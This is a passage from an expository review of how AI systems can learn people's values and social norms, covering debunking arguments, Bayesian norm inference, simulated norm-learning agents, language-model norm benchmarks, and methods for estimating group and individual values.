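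Dale and Saad also consider a more ambitious version of the argument, which concludes that our values are deeply mistaken in ways we cannot correct. If it were sound, nobody could say what values an AI system should have. This conclusion goes well beyond the pill example, which shows only that a belief lacks support. Dale and Saad use the ambitious version to illustrate the problem and consider it less plausible than more limited arguments.

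Their case that designers should take debunking seriously doesn't require any of these arguments to be sound:

1. An AI system needs some target, such as people's preferences, the result of a fair procedure, or a moral principle.
2. Debunking arguments can bear on any of these. People may want their values to take account of the best evidence, for example, and a procedure that counts everyone's preferences may have to decide what to do about prejudices.
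3. Capable systems will encounter the arguments anyway, because designers can't reliably remove them from the data or prevent a system from reconstructing them.
4. Therefore designers have to consider how a system will respond.

One could object to the step about prejudices that a learner's job is to find out what people value, whether or not those values are justified. This objection works for a personal assistant that affects only its owner, and Dale and Saad accept something like it in that case. It is much less convincing for a system that makes decisions on behalf of a whole society, where one group's prejudice can harm another group. The claim about capable systems seems reasonable, though a system could understand an argument without changing its goals because of it.

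Dale and Saad argue that a system responding to a debunking argument should err on the side of changing its values too little, because an incorrect response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. This caution makes value lock-in more likely, so they want human overseers to be able to correct the system. They also suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They admit that this would be much less appealing where doing nothing is dangerous, as on a highway.

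A similar argument applies to social norms. Boyd and Richerson's result implies that punishment could have preserved a rule whether or not it was good for the community. This undermines the common reasoning that a rule must be good because everyone has always kept it. The rule may still be good, and we can often find out by looking at its effects. It is much harder to find out whether evolution led us to the moral truth.

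### From what people do to what a machine ought to do

Even a perfect account of people's norms would describe only what they do and approve of. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that researchers who build machines to imitate people overlook this. They call such alignment mimetic, and accuse it of the naturalistic fallacy:

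1. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do.
2. Mimetic alignment starts from purely descriptive premises about people's behavior, preferences or statements.
3. Therefore it gives no grounds for a conclusion about what a machine ought to do.

Philosophers disagree about how robust the first premise is, but it is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. For example, lying doesn't become ethical just because few people tell the truth. The second premise is easier to challenge, because designers can add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that the argument is then valid, but they give two reasons to reject the added premise. The first is that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too. The second is that people don't want each other, let alone machines, to have all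 the values they observe.

These are good objections to copying behavior. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began repeating the racist and misogynistic messages that Twitter users sent it. Value learning, however, tries to separate what people value from what they do. Someone who cheats on his taxes, for example, may still want honest government. Designers could replace the premise with a more careful one, for example that a machine ought to help people live by the values they would endorse on reflection. The new premise would meet both objections, but it is a moral claim that somebody has to defend, because data about behavior can't establish it.

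Kim and colleagues prefer to anchor machines to moral principles. One of these is a consistency test, which an action passes only if the person can rationally expect his reasons for it to still hold when everyone with those reasons does the same. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would improve its security and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. The principle doesn't depend on how many people steal. But designers must still choose it over other principles, and people disagree about moral principles as well as about conduct. Voting doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

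They also accept that an anchored machine needs facts about people, including facts about their moral opinions, to apply its principles. Pulling out of a side street may be considerate in a city where drivers on the main road expect it and slow down, but it could kill someone in a city where nobody slows down. The principle of not endangering others is the same in both cities, but a machine would have to learn the local norm to know what the principle requires.

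## Inferring norms and desires together

A learner could separate the wishes of the man with the wine from his neighbors' disapproval by watching him both in public and at home, but it seldom sees people at home. It can more often watch many people in the same place. If they share the same norms but have different desires, something tiresome that most of them do is probably due to a norm, and something that only one of them does is probably due to that person's desires. The most direct way to combine the psychological and sociological models is to build in the assumption that norms are shared and desires differ, and have the learner infer both from the same behavior.

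### A norm and three strangers

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. The cafeteria has a place to return trays at the far end, but no sign about using it. One person returns a tray, a second leaves without doing so, and a third loudly scolds the second.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a learner could reason about this scene. It begins with a probability of 0.5 that there is a norm of returning trays. It assumes that people return their trays 90 percent of the time if there is a norm and 30 percent of the time if there isn't. When somebody leaves a tray, it expects a bystander to rebuke them 40 percent of the time if there is a norm and 5 percent of the time otherwise. After the first person returns a tray, the probability of the norm is

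$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

The second person's failure is seven times as likely without a norm (0.7 against 0.1), so the probability that there is a norm falls to 0.30. The rebuke is eight times as likely with a norm, and raises the probability to 0.77. If the bystander had said nothing, the probability would have fallen only a little further, from 0.30 to 0.21, because people usually let a breach pass even where there is a norm.

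To infer desires as well, the learner needs to assume something about how they combine with the norm. Suppose that one person in four likes returning trays. Without a norm, these people return them 90 percent of the time and everyone else 10 percent of the time. With a norm, the figures are 96 and 88 percent. (These average out at the 30 and 90 percent above.) The learner can now also estimate the probability that the first person likes returning trays:

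| What the learner has seen | Probability of the norm | Probability that the first person likes returning trays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| First person returns a tray | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Second person leaves a tray | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Third person scolds the second | 0.77 | 0.38 |

The last two changes in the right-hand column come entirely from other people's behavior. When the second person leaves a tray, a norm becomes less plausible, so the first person's walk across the room seems more likely to reflect personal preference. The rebuke makes a norm plausible again. A learner without norms in its model would have put the probability at 0.75 after the first person's walk and kept it there whatever the others did.

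The result depends heavily on the assumption that norms are shared and desires aren't. Everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter, and a learner without information about the cold would infer a norm. It would also wrongly infer a norm in a cafeteria where everyone happened to like returning trays, if it kept assuming that only one in four people does. Observing more diners would strengthen this wrong conclusion. Observing whether people rebuke one another would help, because they have less reason to do so over a matter of taste.

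### How people make the same inference

Tan and Ong wanted to know whether ordinary people reason in this way. They compared three models, each with an actor who can keep or break a possible norm and a judge who can object to a breach. Both have desires of their own. The models differ in what the norm affects:

- In the fully connected model, the norm affects what people want, and norm and desire each affect what they do. This allows for internalization, but also for someone who complies without wanting to.
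- In the joint effect model, the norm affects what people do but not what they want.
- In the desire mediation model, the norm affects what people do only by changing what they want.

Tan and Ong also tested two "lesioned" models, one without norms and one without desires.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through an online labor market. Each participant read two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who saw this, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy. For each story, Tan and Ong randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. Four groups' answers supplied the models' probabilities. These groups answered questions such as how likely the norm was to exist, or how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there was a norm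 but Bailey didn't want to. The fifth group, of about 50 people, judged what the characters' actions revealed about the norm and about their desires. Tan and Ong then tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's judgments from the other groups' answers.

The judgments moved in the same directions as in the cafeteria illustration. People thought the norm less likely after a breach and more likely again after a rebuke. The models' correlations with the judgments were:

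| Model | Tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The littering results favor the fully connected model. Desire mediation explains Avery's littering mainly by a wish to litter, so it assigns the norm too high a probability afterward. In the fully connected model, the littering is direct evidence against the norm, and Avery's apparent wish to litter is further evidence, because people are less likely to want to litter where there is a norm against it.

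Tan and Ong conclude that accurate inferences need both norms and desires, but only the littering story clearly supports this. In the tray results, the desires-only model does exactly as well as the fully connected model, and the two models that Tan and Ong reject do better than both. The desires-only model contains no norm to infer, so its score presumably reflects only the judgments about desires, which would make the tie less damaging to their conclusion. Small differences here are also weak evidence, because each correlation seems to rest on about eight averaged judgments.

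Tan and Ong suggest two reasons for the unclear result. Participants differed a lot in how much influence they gave to norms, and some may have had different models in mind. Many were also certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, which left little room for their belief to rise. Tan and Ong's better evidence for the fully connected model comes from the groups that supplied the probabilities. In both stories, these participants thought that a norm would change what people wanted, which the joint effect model rules out. They also thought that it would change what people did even if their wants stayed the same, which desire mediation rules out.

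The study tests how people infer norms, not whether their inferences are true. The stories had no hidden fact about whether the restaurant expected people to return their trays, so no participant could be right or wrong. Tan and Ong say they are modeling intuitions, not proposing a theory of what norms are. A learner that copied these intuitions perfectly would presumably also copy people's mistakes, including those of the Saudi husbands who misjudged one another.

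The link from norms to desires in the fully connected model could be especially misleading. Suppose the learner assumes that a norm in the cafeteria raises the share of people who like returning trays from 25 to 60 percent. Once it is sure of the norm, it will estimate a 62 percent chance that someone who returns a tray likes doing so. If it assumes instead that norms don't affect desires, it will estimate 27 percent. People return their trays at nearly the same rate in both cases (93 and 90 percent), so it would take a long time to learn from watching them which assumption was correct. In Riyadh, a learner that assumed norms shape desires would have taken the custom about wives' jobs as evidence that husbands privately supported it.

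### Learning a whole system of norms

The cafeteria has only one possible norm, but a newcomer to a real community has to work out which of many possible rules are in force. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built artificial agents that try to do this in a simulated orchard. The agents gain 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster where there are more of them and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Each agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

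Norms in this world are prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition might forbid picking apples on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger and a deadline. For example, when more than 30 percent of the river is dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within the next 20 steps. An agent that believes in a norm treats breaking it as undesirable, even though nobody will punish the agent for doing so.

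Each agent starts with some probability for every possible set of norms $N$ and updates it after watching what the others do:

$$P_{t+1}(N) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, N)\; P_t(N)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $h$ is what has happened up to now, and $a$ is what the other agents do next. The term $\pi(a \mid h, s, N)$ is the probability that they would do $a$ if all of them knew that the norms were $N$ and planned accordingly. The other agents may in fact be uncertain about the norms too, but Oldenburg and Tan assume they know them so that each agent doesn't have to work out what every other agent believes about the norms.

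The full calculation would still be impossible, because Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents 68 candidate norms, which can form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ different sets. So they had the agents update their belief in each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. The probability of an action comes from the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$, and breaking a norm lowers the action's value by 1.

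In a simplified case, an agent has two equally good options, one of which would break a candidate norm. The agent avoids that option 73 percent of the time if the norm exists and 50 percent of the time if it doesn't. Each time the learner observes the agent avoiding it, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.46. The learners began with a probability of 0.05 for each candidate and counted a norm as learned at 0.95. Reaching that threshold would take 16 such observations.

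In the first experiment, a single learner watched three experienced agents who knew and followed up to five norms. When all five were in force, it had learned an average of 83 percent of them after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that trial-and-error methods need. But their learner had considerable advantages. Its list of possible norms included the correct ones, and it already had a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings and of the other agents. It also didn't have to infer what they wanted, since every agent valued an apple equally. The framework allows for individual desires, but the experiments test only how well agents infer norms when those desires are effectively known.

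Even so, the learner acquired many norms that nobody was following. With five norms in force, only 32 percent of those it accepted were correct. More observation made this worse, since the share had been 47 percent a quarter of the way through. The averages imply that it accepted about 13 norms, about nine of which were not in force. Some of these errors are fairly harmless. A learner that has acquired a rule to clean the river at 30 percent dirt may also accept rules about cleaning it at 40 and 50 percent, because it evaluates each candidate separately and doesn't account for the first rule already explaining what it has observed.

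Other errors were real misunderstandings. The learner came to believe that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty. No such rule existed, but the river seldom got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". The learner also made the opposite mistake. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the orchard, and the farmer often failed. The learner gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4 because it took the failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist, rather than that paying was difficult. A learner that judged people's duties to their aging parents by how often they visited could make the same mistake.

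Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether norms would outlast the agents who first knew them. They placed six agents in the orchard, two for each role, and replaced each one at the end of its life with a newcomer that had only a weak belief in any norm. The prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even with lives of 600 steps, and the agents eventually forgot all of them. A newcomer could learn a prohibition by watching the other five agents, but it could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also chose which norms to follow every ten steps by drawing them at random according to their current beliefs. They would abandon a duty halfway through if they didn't draw it again, which gave the next newcomer even less to learn from.

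### Believing in norms that nobody had

In the first experiment, the assumption that everyone knows the norms was true of the agents the learner watched. Oldenburg and Tan also tested three learners together, none of whom knew any norms. There were no sanctions. Each agent regularly sampled a set of norms according to its beliefs and followed them for 15 steps.

Suppose one agent randomly draws a rule against moving while facing east, and so stands still whenever it faces that way. The others assume it knows the norms, so they take its stillness as evidence that the rule exists. This makes them more likely to draw the rule and follow it themselves. The first agent sees them standing still, assumes that they know the norms, and becomes more confident in the rule, even though their behavior is partly a result of its own random draw.

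The agents converged on shared norms, many of them useless. The rule about facing east appeared in apparently six of the 13 runs. A useful rule, that egalitarians should clean the river when more than 30 percent of it is dirty, appeared in about eight. In the runs with the east-facing rule, the agents' belief in it eventually made it a norm in one sense, because everyone followed it and expected the others to. An observer who inferred a norm at that point would be correct, but the rule provided nothing that any agent wanted, and no agent had known it beforehand. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can keep almost any rule in place. Here the agents' willingness to follow whatever norms they believed in was enough, and Oldenburg and Tan think this built-in motivation is probably why useless norms persisted.

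The same could happen with machines that learn norms from people and from one another. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that a team never sends email on Fridays, and so stops sending email on those days. A second assistant that counts the first as a knowledgeable member of the team will treat this as new evidence for the rule. A designer could reduce this risk by having learners give less weight to the behavior of other learners, but the assumption would then lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

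Leaving out sanctions also deprived the agents of useful evidence. In the cafeteria, one rebuke was stronger evidence than the breach that provoked it. Oldenburg and Tan note that a sanction both shows that a norm exists and gives others a reason to comply, and that their framework could represent both effects. If the agents had expected violations of a norm to draw occasional rebukes, the absence of rebukes for moving while facing east would gradually have counted against that rule.

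### When the norm depends on the relationship

Many norms don't apply equally to everyone, so a learner that looks for a single shared norm can also miss one that exists. Suppose it sees ten of twenty people in the cafeteria return their trays. With the earlier numbers, the probability of a norm falls to about 0.0002. But the ten may be staff with a strict rule about trays, while the others are visitors who have never heard of it.

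What people expect of one another also depends on how well they know each other. Friends may eat from the same plate, whereas two people who met that morning probably won't. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added this to inverse planning, which is cognitive scientists' name for reward inference when they use it to model how people understand each other's actions. In their model, the value of an action to a pair of people is

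$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\, \text{effort}(a) - w_d\, \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the reward, which depends on how much the pair want something ($d$) and how fully the action provides it ($g$). The second is the physical effort. The third is the discomfort of exposing themselves to each other, for example by sharing saliva or secrets. This discomfort shrinks as their intimacy $I$ rises from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly. The three weights $w$ set the relative importance of the terms.

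In one of the experiments' stories, two people at a food truck could share a burrito. They can leave without it, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or take turns biting it. In an example with invented numbers, leaving is worth 0. Cutting is worth 2.4 if there is a knife nearby and 0.3 if the nearest one is far away. Taking turns is worth 2.7 to a close couple and 0.3 to two new colleagues. An observer starts with even odds on whether the pair are a couple or colleagues, then sees them take turns. If there was a knife nearby, the observer should give an 85 percent chance that they are a couple. If the nearest knife was far away, the chance is only 70 percent, since colleagues might also have taken turns to avoid a long walk.

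Chen and colleagues tested the model on 1,554 adults in the United States in six preregistered experiments. Participants read 16 short stories and gave judgments before and after learning what the pair did. Four experiments used food, and the other two used different forms of exposure, such as lending someone a sweaty towel, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. A language model, Llama 3.3, generated other actions the pair could have taken and scored each action for reward, effort and risk. The probabilistic model then worked backward from the pair's choice.

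People's judgments depended on the relationship much as the model predicts. When they knew the relationship, they took sharing as stronger evidence that a formal pair wanted the food, and refusing to share as stronger evidence that an intimate pair didn't. When they had to infer the relationship, they took shared bites as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or the food was hard to cut. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's average judgments was 0.991 when participants inferred desires, 0.987 when they inferred relationships, and 0.988 in the experiments without food. Weights estimated from the food stories alone predicted judgments about the other stories nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.977.

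These correlations make the model look better than some of the other results do. Chen and colleagues had planned to judge it mainly by how much probability it gave to individual participants' answers in stories left out of the fitting. They later made the correlation their main measure and added a step that gives more weight to some of the alternatives the pair rejected. In the version they had registered, the full model did not clearly beat a model without discomfort in two of the three experiments where participants inferred desires. Its large advantage came in the experiments about inferring relationships, which the simpler model cannot represent. The relationship affected people's judgments about desires, but adding it improved predictions of individual answers only slightly.

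The model also treats the pair as a single decision-maker with one set of desires. This is reasonable for a couple who have shared many burritos, but the model can't represent a junior employee who takes a bite because the boss offered it and refusing would seem rude. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modeling actions people perform reluctantly or without consent would require representing each person's beliefs separately. A value learner would need to do this too, or it would infer that the employee wanted to share the food.

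Chen and colleagues used American participants and stories, and asked the language model to answer as a regular adult from the United States. They point out that people elsewhere may find it ordinary to eat from a communal dish or tell an acquaintance their salary. They suspect that intimacy reduces discomfort everywhere, while the acts that cause discomfort vary by place, but they have not tested this.

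### Language models as newcomers

Oldenburg and Tan gave their agents a list of possible norms. Language models can propose norms themselves and already know many real ones, so they might be able to join an unfamiliar group and learn its norms without any special mechanism. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 arbitrary norms that a model would be unlikely to know from its training, such as using only a certain door or walking around a room in a certain direction. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where everyone can see the others' moves and a red cross marks anyone who has just broken the norm. It then has to complete new tasks there without ever breaking the norm.

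Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models in the study, managed this in 55.3 percent of the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 44.0 percent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 percent, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The best human score on each norm averaged 88 percent, so people can do the task, but a typical participant probably did worse.

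The models improved their beliefs mainly after breaking the norm themselves. They learned less from seeing others break it, and almost nothing from seeing others keep it. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, and gave it up only after receiving a penalty for a move of its own that the belief did not explain. A learner that used the tray calculation would have dropped the belief much sooner. Even if each unpunished move were only twice as likely without the rule as with it, five of them would lower the rule's probability from 95 percent to 37 percent.

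The experiment's design may have contributed to this, because the models kept a permanent record of violations but could see other behavior only from the last ten steps. It can't be the whole explanation, since at that rate about 30 of the contrary moves would have been in view at any time. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its score rose from zero to at most 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

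Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested more directly whether language models can separate a group's norms from its members' habits. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise, they reply "No response." Wynn and colleagues found that remembering past discussions was not enough for newcomers to learn the norm. Newcomers did better with an extra component that analyzed the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's own, although the results varied a lot between norms.

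The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. If the norm was to include a smiley face, for example, one agent might also write everything in lower case, and the other might use a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the habits most. With the numbers from the tray example, the probability of a norm would be 0.30 if one agent showed a behavior and the other didn't. A learner that distinguished shared norms from personal desires would therefore have had some reason to doubt that the habits were required.

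Wynn and colleagues next made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the others habits such as writing a sonnet before each answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but most of the newcomers kept copying, and both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell steeply. Both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model the researchers used in the extra component.

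These results seem to conflict with a smaller test by Li and colleagues, who gave all the other agents in their simulated community the same irrelevant habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, but it had two advantages. The test used only norms that it had already mastered, and the red crosses showed exactly which moves had caused offense. In the discussions, a refusal to reply didn't reveal what was wrong with the message. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs to ask whether the others would still have refused if it hadn't behaved in a particular way. It could find out by leaving out the sonnet and seeing whether they reply.

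## Learning the values of a group and of its members

The learners in the cafeteria and the orchard treated norms as shared by everyone and desires as specific to each person. But people in the same group often have similar desires, perhaps because they grew up with the same customs or because people with similar priorities chose the same job. A learner that has estimated how the men in an office generally weigh family against work can use that estimate as a reasonable first guess about a father there whom it has barely observed.

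### What a few choices reveal

A hierarchical model describes the group and its members together. Each person $j$ has a weight $w_j$ on some value, and the members' weights vary around a group mean:

$$w_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat{w}_j \sim N(w_j, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the group mean and $\tau^2$ is the variance between persons. The weight estimated from a person's own choices is $\hat{w}_j$, and $\sigma^2$ measures its uncertainty. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ from all the members' choices. The resulting distribution is a group-level prior, which the learner starts from when it has little data on a person's behavior.

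Suppose an assistant has seen a new father make four choices between work and time at home. They suggest that he puts a weight of 0.8 on time at home, but with a variance of 0.4. The mean in his office is 0.2, and the variance between persons is 0.1. The best estimate is an average of 0.8 and 0.2 that gives more influence to the figure with the smaller variance:

$$\frac{0.8/0.4 + 0.2/0.1}{1/0.4 + 1/0.1} = \frac{4}{12.5} = 0.32.$$

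The estimate stays near the office mean because four choices are a noisy guide and the men in the office don't differ much. If he keeps making choices that suggest 0.8, the estimate gradually approaches that figure:

| Choices observed | Variance of his own evidence | Influence of his own evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
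| 64 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 94% | 0.76 |

The learner could get the office figures by watching 100 colleagues make four choices each. The estimates for each man would have a variance of about 0.5 across the group. Noise in the choices accounts for 0.4 of this, leaving 0.1 for real differences between the men. The 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the father's estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.38.

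When data are scarce, the gain in accuracy is large. Across the whole office, the average squared error is 0.4 for estimates from four choices alone and 0.08 for the combined estimates. However, a learner that ignored everyone's choices and guessed 0.2 for each man would reduce the error to 0.1. Most of the gain therefore comes from what the learner has learned about the office as a whole, and after four choices it still knows very little about the father in particular.

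### The cost to dissenters

Suppose the father's true weight is 0.8. If the learner estimated it many times, each time from four new choices, the estimates from his choices alone would average 0.8, while the combined estimates would average 0.32. The combined estimate still has the smaller squared error (about 0.25 against 0.40) because four choices are so noisy, but it nearly always errs toward the office mean. An assistant that relied on it would keep filling his evenings with meetings. A designer who used these estimates to count such fathers would find very few of them.

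The combined estimate is less accurate than one that ignores the rest of the group for people whose weights are more than about 0.77 from the mean. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 1.4 percent of members are that far out, but real groups may not follow one. In an office where nine men in ten have a weight of 0.10 and the tenth has a weight of 1.15, the mean is still about 0.2 and the variance about 0.1, so the learner would treat this office exactly like the other one. For the tenth man, the squared error is now about 0.59, which is about 50 percent higher than if the learner had ignored his colleagues.

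A learner that knew about the two camps could do much better. Suppose his choices suggest a weight of 1.15. After four choices, the learner would put the chance that he belongs to the minority at only 31 percent. After 16, it would put the chance at 96 percent and estimate his weight at 1.11, while a learner that assumed a bell curve would still estimate 0.68.

Both models also assume that people's behavior reflects their values. If fear of disapproval makes everyone in the office act alike, the learner will underestimate how much the men's values differ. If it estimated the variance between persons at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would estimate the father's weight at 0.21.

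### Children and self-driving cars

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) applies this approach to moral learning, to explain how children can learn to weigh different people's interests from only a few examples. In its model, a child watches how some people trade off the welfare of relatives, friends and strangers. The child infers how much weight each person gives to the welfare of others and what the group has in common, and can then predict the choices of someone they have never met. The child's own values also move toward those of people they care about.

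Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied the idea to machines in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018). They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. The model gives each visitor weights on abstract features of the people at risk, and assumes that these weights vary around those of the visitor's group. A visitor typically judges only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate many separate weights reliably. The model therefore draws much of its information from the group. The team reported that limited data were enough to usefully describe both the individual's values and the group's.

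Visitors to the website give their opinions about hypothetical crashes, and their neighbors won't see the answers. Visitors therefore have little reason to lie, but their answers also give little idea of what people would do or tolerate in traffic.

### Shared meanings and different priorities

After learning each member's values, a learner still needs a way to describe the group. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines several people's values into one way of behaving. The method learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then uses a person's comparisons between pairs of behaviors to decide how much weight each function gets. The resulting behavior stays as close as possible, on a weighted average, to what the demonstrators did. This compromise is sensible for a robot that many people share, but it may not match any one person's values.

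Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, instead describe a society by several sets of priorities. They assume that its members agree on what each value means and differ in how important they find it. The meaning of a value, which they call its grounding, is a function that scores every option by how well it serves the value. A train might score high on comfort and low on cost, for example. Each cluster of people has its own weights, and its members rank an option $e$ by the weighted sum

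$$A_l(e) = \sum_i w_l^{i} A_i(e),$$

where $A_i(e)$ is the score on value $i$ and $w_l^i$ is the weight that cluster $l$ gives to it. They judge a description of a society by three properties:

- Coherence is how often the shared meanings agree with people's own judgments about which option better serves a value.
- Representativeness is how often a cluster's weights correctly predict its members' choices, averaged over everyone.
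- Conciseness is how often the two most similar clusters would choose differently. If it is zero, two of the clusters are redundant.

Among the descriptions with the highest coherence, the method looks for the one with the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1 - \text{representativeness}}.$$

An AI system has to learn the meanings of values and their weights together, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show why with a small example, adapted here to trains. Train A is the fastest and most expensive, train B is the slowest and cheapest, and train C is in between on both. A traveler likes A best, then B, then C. If A scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.3 on both, then weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness give A 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.3, which matches the traveler's order. But C could also score 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for cheapness without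 changing how the trains rank on either value. C's total would then always fall between the other two, so no weights could put it last. A system that fixed the scores before learning the weights might choose scores that can't represent the traveler's preferences.

The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices and adjusting the weights and meanings to fit. It also occasionally makes random changes, such as adding or removing a cluster, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

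Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on a Swiss survey in which 388 travelers each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single set of weights matched 80.7 percent of the choices, and three clusters matched 84.5 percent. The averages over ten runs were:

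| Main priority | Travelers | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Choices matched | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

The algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trips, so it is encouraging that business travelers were overrepresented in the cluster that cared about time. The similar finding about shoppers and cost is much weaker, because 16 percent of 38 travelers is only about six people. These patterns also may not reflect values. A business traveler whose employer pays the fare has a good reason to take the faster train, but might choose the cheaper one for a personal trip on Saturday.

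The researchers also partly chose the number of clusters. The algorithm always used as many as they allowed, and two was the best number by their formula. They preferred three because two clusters matched only 81.5 percent of the choices, hardly more than a single cluster did.

Coherence was perfect in every run, but this doesn't show that the travelers agreed about what the values meant, because the researchers had constructed the judgments themselves. They counted a faster train as more time-efficient for everybody, and a cheaper one as more cost-efficient. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains. In the 28 percent of cases where these two criteria conflicted, the judgments didn't constrain how the algorithm interpreted comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the single set of weights favored comfort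 almost exclusively. The lack of constraint might also have enlarged the comfort cluster.

Assuming that people agree on what a value means is a much stronger assumption for moral values than for trains. The two communities that used the app for mutual help both valued fairness but understood it differently. A learner built on a shared meaning would have to attribute their different judgments to different weights, and might infer that one community cared less about fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

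### Simulated societies

Many values show in a whole course of action rather than in separate decisions such as train choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of actions. The learner now also learns how to act on each cluster's behalf. During learning, members compare pairs of behaviors and say which they prefer overall and which better serves each value.

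The researchers tested this on two simulated societies whose true values they knew. One had 15 firefighters, who differed in how they weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The other had 28 car drivers, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons held back from training, the new method correctly predicted 96.8 percent of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8 percent of the drivers'. The 2025 method predicted 91.5 and 77.1 percent, and the rewards it learned led to incompetent behavior in both simulations. This is a good reason not to rely too much on how well the 2025 method fitted the Swiss travelers.

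The new method found four or five clusters among the firefighters, who had five different sets of weights. It found between four and six among the drivers, who had 14 sets. The method is partly meant to merge similar drivers, but a driver in a merged cluster loses out in the same sort of way as the father in the office. The researchers also gave every simulated person the same meanings for the values and a simple weighted sum to combine them, so the results provide little evidence about societies where these assumptions are false.

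A related method, presented in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), learns what each value means and then estimates separate weights for each agent, without forming groups. This avoids pulling anyone's weights toward those of a cluster, but the method cannot use other members' choices to help when a person has made few choices.

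### Cultural groups in a virtual kitchen

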